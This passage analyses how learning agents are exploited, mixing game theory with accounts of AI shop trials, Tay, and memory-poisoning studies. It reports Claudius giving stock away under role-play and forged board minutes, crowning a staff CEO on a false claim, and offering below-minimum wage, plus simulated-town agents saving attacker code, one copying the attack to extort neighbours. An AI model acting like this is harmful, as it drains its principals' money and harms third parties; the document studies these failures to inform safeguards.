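A learner who tries a bad move in Kuhn poker loses a chip or two, and the next hand starts afresh. But when a partner may be playing either grim trigger or always-cooperate, a single experimental defection can end cooperation permanently, so no learner can guarantee the best reply to both. Powers and Shoham used this point in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* to argue for more modest goals for learners.

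The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show the size of the loss. An agent that never defects earns 3 points a round from either partner, but it could have earned 5 from the unconditional cooperator. An agent that defects once to find out earns at most 1 a round from the grim-trigger partner afterwards, instead of 3. If the agent makes the test with probability p, its long-run shortfall per round is:

against always-cooperate: 2(1 − p)

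against grim trigger: 2p

If the learner tosses a coin, it falls 1 point a round short with either partner, and no other strategy does better in the worse of the two cases. More experience with the same partner doesn't help.

Even honest agents have reasons to test their partners. A designer could object that an agent shouldn't take advantage of someone who always cooperates, and that if it is content with 3 points a round, it never needs to run the test. But a camera buyer might ask a regular supplier for a discount, or dispute a small fee, to see how the supplier responds. Some suppliers will negotiate, and others will stop answering.

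Testing whether a hostile partner might start cooperating can also take many bad rounds. Powers and Shoham describe a partner stuck in defection who returns to cooperating with a small probability, δ, after each round in which the agent cooperates. Telling this partner from one who always defects takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. If δ is 1%, the agent must cooperate for about 100 rounds on average before the partner changes, earning 0 each time instead of 1. If the partner never changes, the agent loses those points and gains nothing in return.

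One remedy is to consider only partners whose mistakes or habits let the learner recover from a bad start, such as those who take every action with some probability after any history. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* imposes this condition on one of its classes of partner and concedes that it is relatively strong. The other remedy is to compare the learner's earnings with the most it could still earn after the worst possible opening moves, so that it isn't penalized for risks it had to take in trusting a partner.

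Even then, the learning is slow. A partner who remembers the last k rounds of a two-action game can respond differently to each of 4^k histories, which is 1,024 for five rounds and over a million for ten. Powers and Shoham's algorithm needs an exploration period that grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory. In their experiments, each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and they reported the average payoff over the last 20,000.

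The problem is easier with many similar partners. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that a learner who meets a series of partners from the same population starts fresh with each one. It can lose one grim-trigger seller's cooperation, remember how that seller reacted, and cooperate with the rest. In their example, an auctioneer sells to a pool of bidders. Nobody can take back a bid, but the process starts again with the next item. The camera agent could do the same if sellers use similar strategies and don't warn each other about it. If they share reviews, testing one seller may end the agent's dealings with all of them.

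### Partners who forgive everything

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that the problem isn't limited to grim trigger. Even if partners always give the agent another chance after its early mistakes, that alone doesn't ensure that it can learn to cooperate with them.

In one game, the two sides want the same thing. Each picks one of N options, and the learner scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. The partner is "open-ended", meaning that if the learner commits to any one option for good, the learner's long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what it did before. This rules out grim trigger, since no early mistake has permanent consequences. But the partner can take any length of time to respond.

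Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could try an option for a fixed number of rounds and get a good estimate of what it would earn in the long run. Quite ordinary partners break this assumption, such as one who responds to the learner's average behaviour over the whole history. After 1,000 rounds of one choice, the learner may need more than 1,000 rounds of another before this partner changes its response, so each new experiment takes longer as the history grows.

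The main theorem says that for any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against whom the learner falls short of the best fixed option by at least:

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

Here δ can be arbitrarily small. The average shortfall approaches 0.32 out of a maximum payoff of 1 with ten options, and 0.48 with 100 options. With two options the bound shrinks to zero, so this theorem gives no useful minimum for a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma.

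In their proof, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner to defeat each way of learning. If the learner eventually settles on one option, the partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then rewards only the option the learner was least likely to settle on. If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts when it will leave its current option and chooses at random until just after that. Had the learner kept that option a little longer, the partner would have matched it every time. For learners that might do either, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions.

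The result concerns worst-case guarantees. The game goes on forever, only the long-run average counts, and the partner's strategy is built with full knowledge of the learner's algorithm. For learners that decide at random whether to stop exploring, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. The partner in the result would also be an unusual exploiter, because in a game where both sides want to match, failing to match would hurt it as well as the learner.

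Judging the learner more leniently does not help either. Loftin and Oliehoek prove the same bound for a measure like Powers and Shoham's second remedy, which does not penalize the learner for early mistakes with lasting consequences. That remedy works for partners with a short memory but fails when a partner can respond to the entire history.

They suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. In one version, the partner chooses the strategy that does best given its beliefs about the learner, and picks the simplest if several do equally well. A partner who is certain that the learner will never deviate then has no reason to play grim trigger, because a simpler strategy does just as well. In the other version, partners reason to a limited depth: some play fixed strategies, some adapt to fixed strategies, some adapt to those who adapt, and so on up to a maximum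 level.

Both assumptions suit exploiters, who by definition choose their behaviour to profit from it. The assumptions could exclude partners who are elusive for no reason while keeping those who are after the agent's money. However, Loftin and Oliehoek left the development of an algorithm with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

### What the agent never learns about partners it refuses

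An agent that trusts a bad seller finds out when the goods don't arrive, but it learns nothing from refusing a good one. Denrell and March (2001) call this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has worked, so they tend to give up on options that at first looked worse than they are. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

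An agent might stop buying from all sellers without reviews as soon as one of them fails to deliver. If these sellers are all honest but each order has a 5% chance of failing by accident, the chance that the agent gives up on the whole group within ten purchases is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. It will never discover its mistake, because it no longer buys from any of them.

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether people end up too distrustful. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with money. Some found out a stranger's choice only when they trusted that stranger, some found out every time, and some never found out. According to Jeremy Dean's account in *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 videos. They believed that only 52% of the strangers would share the winnings, when 80% would. Those who found out every time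 raised their estimate to 71%.

Participants who got one-sided feedback or no feedback were more cynical than the fully informed group. Their distrust therefore probably predated the game, and one-sided feedback did not remove it.

People have some protection against this trap, because they trust more often than their own beliefs justify. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe two earlier experiments in which participants put the chance that a partner would return their money at 45% and 59% on average, when the true rates were 79% and 90%. Given their beliefs and the risks they said they would accept, only 30% of participants should have handed over their money, but 64% did in one experiment and 56% in the other. Dunning and colleagues attribute this largely to a social norm: people feel they ought to trust, and are reluctant to question a stranger's character.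 An agent trained only to maximise its expected earnings would have no such norm, so it could stop trusting sooner and underestimate others' trustworthiness for longer.

Refusing to deal with every seller who looks suspicious protects the agent's user, but it also slows the learning of new tricks. The agent meets fewer exploiters, so the 22,500-encounter learning process takes even longer. A marketplace can partly make up for this by telling the agent how the sellers it refused treated other buyers, provided other buyers took the risk of dealing with them. The agent then gets close to the full feedback in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment.

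Otherwise, the agent must keep dealing with some partners it distrusts. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes learners more likely to persist with options that really are bad. Suppose the camera agent deals with 50 out of 1,000 sellers it would normally refuse, enough to find out whether the group as a whole is honest. If they are all exploiters who fail to deliver 30% of the time, the agent loses about 15 payments to confirm that it was right to distrust them.

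## What is lost when an agent learns from exploiters in deployment

The third premise is that an agent harms people when it learns from exploiters in deployment. The 15 payments that the camera agent loses while checking sellers it distrusts are somebody's money. How much the loss harms people depends on who bears it, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the people who bear it agreed to the risk.

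### Who bears the loss

The principal usually bears the first loss. If the camera agent sends $300 to a seller who never ships, its user loses $300. The agent's makers can refund the money, much as banks refund card fraud. This moves the loss to a company that chose to take the risk.

People who never deal with the agent can also be harmed. An agent that gives away its user's address book exposes everyone in it to fraud. Harm can also spread from one agent to the next. Researchers at Microsoft who studied networks of agents found that information can pass through a chain of agents that don't detect the attack, which makes the source hard to trace. An attacker can also take over the process agents use to check each other's claims, so that the checks reinforce falsehoods. A small fraction of the agents in the study adopted habits that limited the spread.

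An agent's defences against exploiters can also harm the honest partners it deals with later. A buyer's agent that stops buying from sellers without reviews excludes the honest ones among them, and a seller's agent may raise its prices. Suppose a seller's agent offers items that cost it $40 each, and 5% of customers persuade it to give them one for free. To break even, it must charge each of the other customers about $2.11 more than the item cost (0.05 × $40 / 0.95).

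An encounter can also make the learner itself worse, leaving it with a policy or a set of notes that leads to further losses. The learner has no money of its own, so those losses fall on the people who deal with it next.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the owner of the business bore almost all of the loss. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, helped run the experiment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. It could keep notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

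The customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They got discount codes from it by asking, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Although it failed to protect its own commercial interests, it still followed the norms its designers had trained into it in advance, refusing orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

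Exploitation explains only part of the loss. The shop's net value fell most sharply when Claudius, which had quoted prices without doing any research, bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost. Claudius also passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. Anthropic charted the shop's net value but didn't state the total loss.

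Anthropic also reported that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic never trained the model on the shop's results, so a lesson could persist only in the model's notes or in the recent conversation, and Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial problems. The calculations about unreliable sellers assumed an agent that adds up the evidence from each deal and acts on the total. Claudius had no such procedure, so it learned little from the deals that lost the shop money, and a tenth unwise discount didn't make an eleventh any less likely.

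Anthropic guesses that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the model had to overcome a habit as well as its inexperience with hagglers. Each request for a discount triggered that habit, which training had rewarded many times, and nothing in the shop rewarded the model for refusing.

### What improved the shop

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed many things at once:

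| Change | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | No separate estimate of the effect |
| A required check of prices and delivery times before quoting | Among the most effective changes; higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Better tools: customer records, a web browser, a display of what each item had cost, payment before ordering | The research tools "helped a lot" |
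| A second AI agent as manager | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times the refunds and twice the store credit |
| Firmer prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Customers growing tired of pressing for deals | Some help |

Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. People read the record of what had gone wrong and wrote new instructions, procedures and tools, but the list of changes doesn't include any training on the shop's losses. This is top-down norm instillation informed by real exploitation, and it was mainly Anthropic and Andon Labs who learned from the losses.

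The AI manager's record shows why a rule can look more effective than it is. The manager refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but granted about eight times as many. The shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, Anthropic concluded, shared many of its blind spots.

The last row of the table makes it harder to claim that the agent had become more resistant. An agent gives fewer discounts when customers stop asking for them, even if it is as easy to persuade as before. Anthropic's staff stopped asking largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius accepted this and, after a further suggestion, announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive.

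An agent's attempt to stop its losses can also put other people at risk. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it had no way to identify them. It also tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Colleagues stepped in before either plan went further, but an agent under less supervision might have accused an innocent customer.

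### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes three weeks with the agent in the newspaper's newsroom. The agent started with a balance of $1,000.

The earlier version, running on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a handful of people were talking to it, and refused to order a PlayStation. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One spent more than 140 messages drawing it into a role-play, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom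 later returned the PlayStation, and the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager. At first it turned down price cuts and special requests. Then a journalist posted forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's authority and the shop's profit-making. Claudius told the manager that the minutes looked fabricated, and the manager demanded that a board member confirm them. After further discussion, the manager accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

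The second version still gave in, despite having a better model, a supervisor and a correct diagnosis. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages might have made the model lose track of its goals. If so, exposure weakened the agent in the short run, because every attempt to exploit it added more messages. A manager at Anthropic also said that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the one the public uses, so the result may overstate how easily other versions would give in.

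The trial's safeguards didn't cover the ways it lost money. Stern had to approve every purchase by the first version, and the PlayStation still arrived. However, someone running an experiment for fun may approve things that a shopkeeper would not. The second version could place orders of up to $80 on its own. That limit didn't stop it from giving away stock it already had, and thirteen orders at the limit would have used up the whole starting balance.

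### When users supply the training data

Claudius forgot most of what its customers taught it, but this also kept them from retraining it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of the opposite risk. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and presented it as a program that would learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and the company took it offline. In an apology, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness that the team had overlooked while preparing for other kinds of abuse.

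Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Users could make it repeat their words on command, which produced some of its worst posts, and Lee didn't say in the apology how much of the rest came from learning. Tay shows more clearly who bears the loss. Microsoft was embarrassed, but the people Tay insulted had not agreed to help train it. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users in China, according to Lee, but that success had not prepared the company for Tay's users.

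Later research looked for ways to keep learning from users without trusting all of them. In *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case*, Ju, Xu, Boureau and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that use feedback from both helpful users and trolls to learn which messages are safe. They compared methods that screen each training example separately with methods that judge each user by all of their contributions. Judging users worked best in a variety of settings, because trolls tend to give bad feedback repeatedly. The results were similar on conversations from a deployed chatbot.

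Suppose one user in 20 is a troll who mislabels 80% of messages on purpose, and the rest are helpers who mislabel 10% by mistake. A troll is eight times as likely as a helper to get a given label wrong, but since trolls are rare, the chance that a single wrong label came from a troll is only about 30%. If a user gets six labels out of eight wrong, the chance that the user is a troll is above 99%.

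Filtering works only if the system can tell which labels are wrong. If it compares users with each other to find them, a coordinated group that supplies most of the feedback could make the helpers look like the trolls. Someone who opens a new account for every bad label would also escape the filter, as would the thief who takes one payment and disappears. Filtering makes learning from hostile users safer, but it doesn't produce resistance to exploiters by itself, because the system learns mainly to ignore them.

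### Damage that outlasts the attacker

Exploiters can also damage an agent whose weights never change, by getting text into its notes. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) studies agents that keep a list of scheduled tasks and a memory file that they reload every session. An outsider plants text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and has no further contact with the agent. Text that reaches the task list can take effect at the next scheduled time without a user request, while text that reaches the memory file can stay inactive until a user raises a related subject. A test that covers only the turn in which the attack arrives will miss both effects.

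For the camera agent, the planted text might be a seller's claim that the marketplace no longer covers purchases made through its own payment system. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may start paying honest and dishonest sellers alike by unprotected bank transfer. The agent's user could then lose money even if the original seller never returns.

*AgentCanary* (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks when the harmful content was already in memory, and measured whether they noticed the danger and resisted it. Most models remained vulnerable, apparently because they trusted whatever they retrieved from memory. Even GPT-5.4, a stronger model, was only moderately aware of the danger.

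In the summer of 2026, Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents, observed something similar over a longer period. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian account of the study, describes eight simulated towns of ten agents each. Seven of the towns each ran on a different model, and the eighth used a mix of models. The agents had a currency, private notes and a noticeboard. From the fourth day, the researchers sent them messages that offered free credit and led to harmful code.

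One town had already collapsed by then. Inc. Russia reports that agents in the other seven recognised the threat and warned their neighbours, but some kept interacting with the harmful content. In the town running on a Mistral model, according to Qubit, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the town running on Gemini, an agent found the attacker's link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign had ended and tried to open it, but the researchers had already taken the page down. None of the towns cleaned up what the attack had left behind, although, as Techno-Science points out, someone checking straight after the attack might have thought the problem was over.

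The same study shows how one agent's loss leads to another's. An agent in the Gemini town correctly identified the attack within minutes, but it also learned from the attack how to exploit others, and later copied the attacker's style to get money out of its neighbours.

Corrections did not reliably undo the damage either. On the tenth day, the researchers circulated a false memo that lawmakers were planning to shut the towns down. Agents in the DeepSeek town discovered within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

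Each town ran only once, so the study shows that such things can happen but not how often. The money was also simulated. Emergence AI concluded that safety should depend on the system around an agent rather than on the agent's judgement. For instance, the system could prevent the agent from saving a stranger's text to its notes. Qubit points out that Emergence AI sells services built on this principle, although the data are public.

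Memory can harm honest partners even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines agents that serve many people in turn and carry information from one task into another where it doesn't belong. This happens when an agent stores a record, retrieves it for a similar request, and wrongly applies it in its reply. A camera agent could make the same mistake if it applied its notes on a fraudulent lens seller to an honest seller who listed the same lens.

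Replacing an exploited agent's model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through prompts. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When researchers switched off the dedicated memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. To repair an exploited agent, its makers may have to search its memory and everything it has written.

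### A visible weakness attracts more exploiters

The earlier estimate of 22,500 encounters was based on exploiters making up a fixed 1% of the agent's partners. In practice, the share depends partly on how the agent responds to exploiters, because people who profit from a weakness come back and tell others, and people who fail tend to look elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people might try to trick an agent out of $100. Each attempt succeeds with probability v, and the cost of trying, in time and effort, is spread evenly among them from $0 to $100. Someone who knows v tries only if the expected gain of 100v dollars exceeds their cost. About 1,000v people therefore try, and a fraction v of them succeed:

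expected loss = 1,000 × v × v × $100

At a success rate of 10%, 100 people try and the agent loses $1,000. At 20%, 200 people try and it loses $4,000. Doubling the success rate quadruples the loss because it also doubles the number of attempts. For the same reason, a defence that halves the success rate cuts the loss by three quarters.

The office shop had some of these features. Many customers used discounts that others had already obtained, and one joking request for a tungsten cube started a run of orders for metal. But much of the appeal in the office was fun, which wore off. Thieves who make money have less reason to stop, so a quiet period after the first wave of attacks is less reassuring in a public marketplace than in an office.

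A weak agent gathers experience of exploiters faster, but much of it is repetitive because new exploiters have good reason to copy a trick that already works. In the calculation with 50 tricks, a hundred more encounters with a familiar trick bring the agent no closer to resisting the other 49, and each can still cost money if the agent hasn't learned from the first. An exploiter who understands how the agent updates can gain even more by shaping what it learns.

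### When small losses are a fair price

A defender of learning in deployment can reply that these losses are small. The newsroom trial cost hundreds of dollars and exposed weaknesses in a version of the agent that had seemed much improved. If fixing one of those weaknesses saved one dollar on each of 100,000 shopping agents, the savings would be 100 times a $1,000 loss. People accept similar losses when a trainee shopkeeper gives the wrong change.

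The reply is convincing where the losses are small, reversible and borne by people who agreed to them, but these conditions are stricter than they sound. The losses have to be small when added up across every copy of the agent. A limit of $20 per user protects each user well, but if 100,000 agents share a weakness, exploiters can take $2 million before anyone fixes it. A loss is reversible only if it leaves nothing behind in the agent's memory or with other people. The makers can restore a copy of the agent's notes from before an attack, but only if they know when it happened, and they also lose whatever the agent has learned from honest partners since. Everyone who bears the loss has to consent, and a user's agreement doesn't cover the people in the user's address book.

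| Deployment | Small in total? | Reversible? | Did those who bear the loss agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop | Yes | Mostly, by adding money and correcting instructions | Yes |
| The newsroom shop | Yes | Partly; the PlayStation went back | Yes |
| Tay | No | No; people had already read the posts | No |
| Shopping agent with refunds and a limit on total losses | Yes, if the limit covers all copies | Money yes, leaked personal data no | Users can; honest sellers it wrongly refuses usually haven't |
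| Agent in charge of savings or medical records | No | Often not | Rarely everyone affected |

Invited testing also meets the condition of consent. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, researchers recruited twenty colleagues to try to break a group of agents over two weeks. The premise is therefore false for pilots like these but true for much of what companies want agents to do. A shopping agent falls in between, and its makers can make it safer by refunding losses, keeping personal data out of its reach, and having a person review each seller before the agent blacklists it. That review takes staff time, but without it the agent may blacklist honest sellers because of what it learned from exploiters.

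## How an exploiter can use the learning itself

Even an agent that draws the right lesson from every encounter can lose to an exploiter who knows how it learns. The exploiter can behave so that giving in is the agent's best option, and the agent will then learn to give in.

### Giving in to a bully

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each side can yield or insist. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent trade every week, and someone has to pay for insured shipping. If both yield, they split the cost. If only one insists, the other pays, and if both insist, the sale falls through. With the payoffs from that paper, buyer first:

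| | Seller yields | Seller insists |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Buyer insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Against a seller who insists every week, the buyer gets 0.25 by yielding and nothing by insisting. A buyer that learns from its results will therefore settle on yielding, and the seller will get 1 a week. If they took turns yielding, each would average 0.625.

The agent could hold out for a while, but a seller who expects it to learn to give in can wait. Compared with taking turns, the seller loses 0.625 in each week of deadlock and gains 0.375 in each week after the agent gives in. The seller therefore recovers the losses from 30 weeks of deadlock 50 weeks after the agent gives in. An agent that learns faster gives in sooner, so the seller loses less by bullying it.

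A stubborn agent, which insists whenever the seller won't take turns, can do better than the adaptive agent. Sellers who observe an agent's behavior before choosing their approach would take turns with a stubborn one, because bullying it earns them nothing. But the stubborn agent also earns nothing from a seller who insists no matter what. If a fraction f of sellers are like that, it averages 0.625(1 − f), while the adaptive agent gets 0.25 from every seller, so the stubborn agent does better as long as f is below 60%. DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm that adapts to its partner but punishes bullying, to get some of the benefits of both.

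### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Simple bullying doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to constant defection is to defect as well. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that reward the other player for cooperating but keep most of the gains. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns each player 1 a round. An extortioner with an extortion factor of χ makes sure that, in the long run:

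extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (victim's average − 1)

This holds whatever the victim does. The extortioner only needs to remember the previous round. For a factor of 3, one such strategy is:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Extortioner cooperated, victim defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| Extortioner defected, victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
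| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. The victim earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of about 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 and 5, an average of about 3.73. A victim that cooperates less often, choosing at random each round, earns less:

| Victim cooperates | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
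|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of the time | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A learner that tries small changes and keeps those that raise its score will therefore drift towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5 and ten variants of the learner. Every variant ended up cooperating fully and scoring 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens, but a much larger set of trials gave the same result.

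More experience doesn't help the victim, because every round is more evidence that cooperating raises its payoff. A longer memory doesn't help either. Press and Dyson prove that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory does exactly as well as some strategy that also remembers one round. The victim even earns more than its security value of 1, so a designer who checked only that guarantee would find nothing wrong.

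The extortioner can take only so much, because the victim needs some reason to cooperate. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases the extortioner's best score only from 3.73 to 4.13 and leaves the victim with 1.31. A victim that learns slowly or imprecisely might not notice such a small incentive. At a factor of 1, the two players always score the same, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that achieves this.

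The victim can also refuse to cooperate. Defecting every round lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might notice and settle for less. To reason this way, the victim needs what they call a theory of mind, a view of its opponent as someone who could change strategy in response. If the extortioner is a program that nobody is watching, the victim lowers its own payoff by refusing and gains nothing in return.

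### How people respond to extortion

People do refuse to be extorted. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told what they were playing against. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but were built never to earn more than their partner. Against all four, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

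The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated. The extortionate programs still earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. When a student cooperated 10% less often against the stronger extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents.

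Hilbe and colleagues attribute the students' resistance largely to a concern for fairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. Simple reciprocity could also produce much of the same pattern. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student who played tit-for-tat would eventually get stuck in mutual defection with them. The students did reciprocate, cooperating 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Either way, they had this resistance before the experiment began, whereas an agent trained only to maximise its score may have nothing similar.

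*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from another laboratory experiment. When the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer, they eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. People who know that a program can't be shamed into fairness have less reason to punish it. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have paid. These conditions are closer to those of an AI agent that makes thousands of trades with another company's software.

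Bargaining power also affects how well extortion works. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave some players a stronger position than others. In the version with player replacement, stronger players who extorted earned an average of 27.1 cents, while those who didn't earned 22.1. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of those who didn't extort. A seller with plenty of other customers has a similar advantage over a single buyer's agent. Without such an advantage, extortion between people is riskier. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only ended the cooperation.

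### Why low regret does not protect the learner

A no-regret algorithm, one whose average regret shrinks towards zero, can still have these problems. External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so a buyer in Chicken that always yields to an insistent seller has no regret, because yielding was the best response each week to a seller who insisted. This measure ignores the fact that the seller insisted because the buyer was going to yield.

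With an extortioner, external regret is misleading in the opposite direction. A fully cooperative victim earns 1.91 a round, but would have earned 3.55 by always defecting against the moves the extortioner actually made. If the victim did switch to always defecting, the extortioner would stop cooperating too, and both would end up with 1.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how much a player, the optimiser, can earn against an opponent it knows to be a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which the optimiser would earn if it could announce its strategy in advance and the learner then gave its best reply. They prove that in a long enough game the optimiser can get as close as it likes to this value per round, provided that each of the learner's moves is the best reply to some strategy the optimiser could play. In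 Chicken, the Stackelberg value is 1, which is what the bully gets.

The optimiser can sometimes get even more. Take this game from their paper, with the optimiser's payoff first and a very small payoff set to 0.01:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

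The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 a round. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 a round, whatever the learner's reply.

Now suppose that the learner always plays whichever move would have earned the most against the optimiser's moves so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The totals that the learner compares are:

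| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left until about round 505 and then switches to Right. Mid is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but its total is so far behind that the learner never plays it. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 495 rounds, which averages almost 1 a round over the whole game. The learner earns about 0 overall. It has no external regret, because no single move played throughout would have earned more than 0.

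Deng and colleagues prove this for all "mean-based" algorithms, which almost always avoid a move whose total past reward is clearly lower than another's. Several of the most widely used no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and EXP3. A shopping agent that judges a seller by its average over all past deals has a similar weakness, because the seller can raise its average with good deals and then offer bad ones while the average is still high.

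### What stronger kinds of regret restore

The learner in this game could have earned 495 more by playing Mid instead every time it played Right. Swap regret measures such missed gains, meaning how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of one move with another, choosing the replacement for each move separately. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a learner with low swap regret can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two moves, or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

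This prevents the trick with Top and Bottom, but the Stackelberg value can still be bad for the learner. The limit already applies in Chicken because the buyer has only two moves, and the seller still gets 1 while the buyer gets 0.25.

The learner often has private information. A buyer's agent knows how much its user would pay for a lens, while the seller knows only what buyers in general will pay. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) examines what the optimiser can guarantee itself in such games against any no-regret learner, and whether some learning algorithms hold it to that minimum. The paper defines polytope swap regret, which extends swapping to complete plans, such as a bid for every value the lens might have to the user. A learner that keeps its polytope swap regret low holds the optimiser to the minimum.

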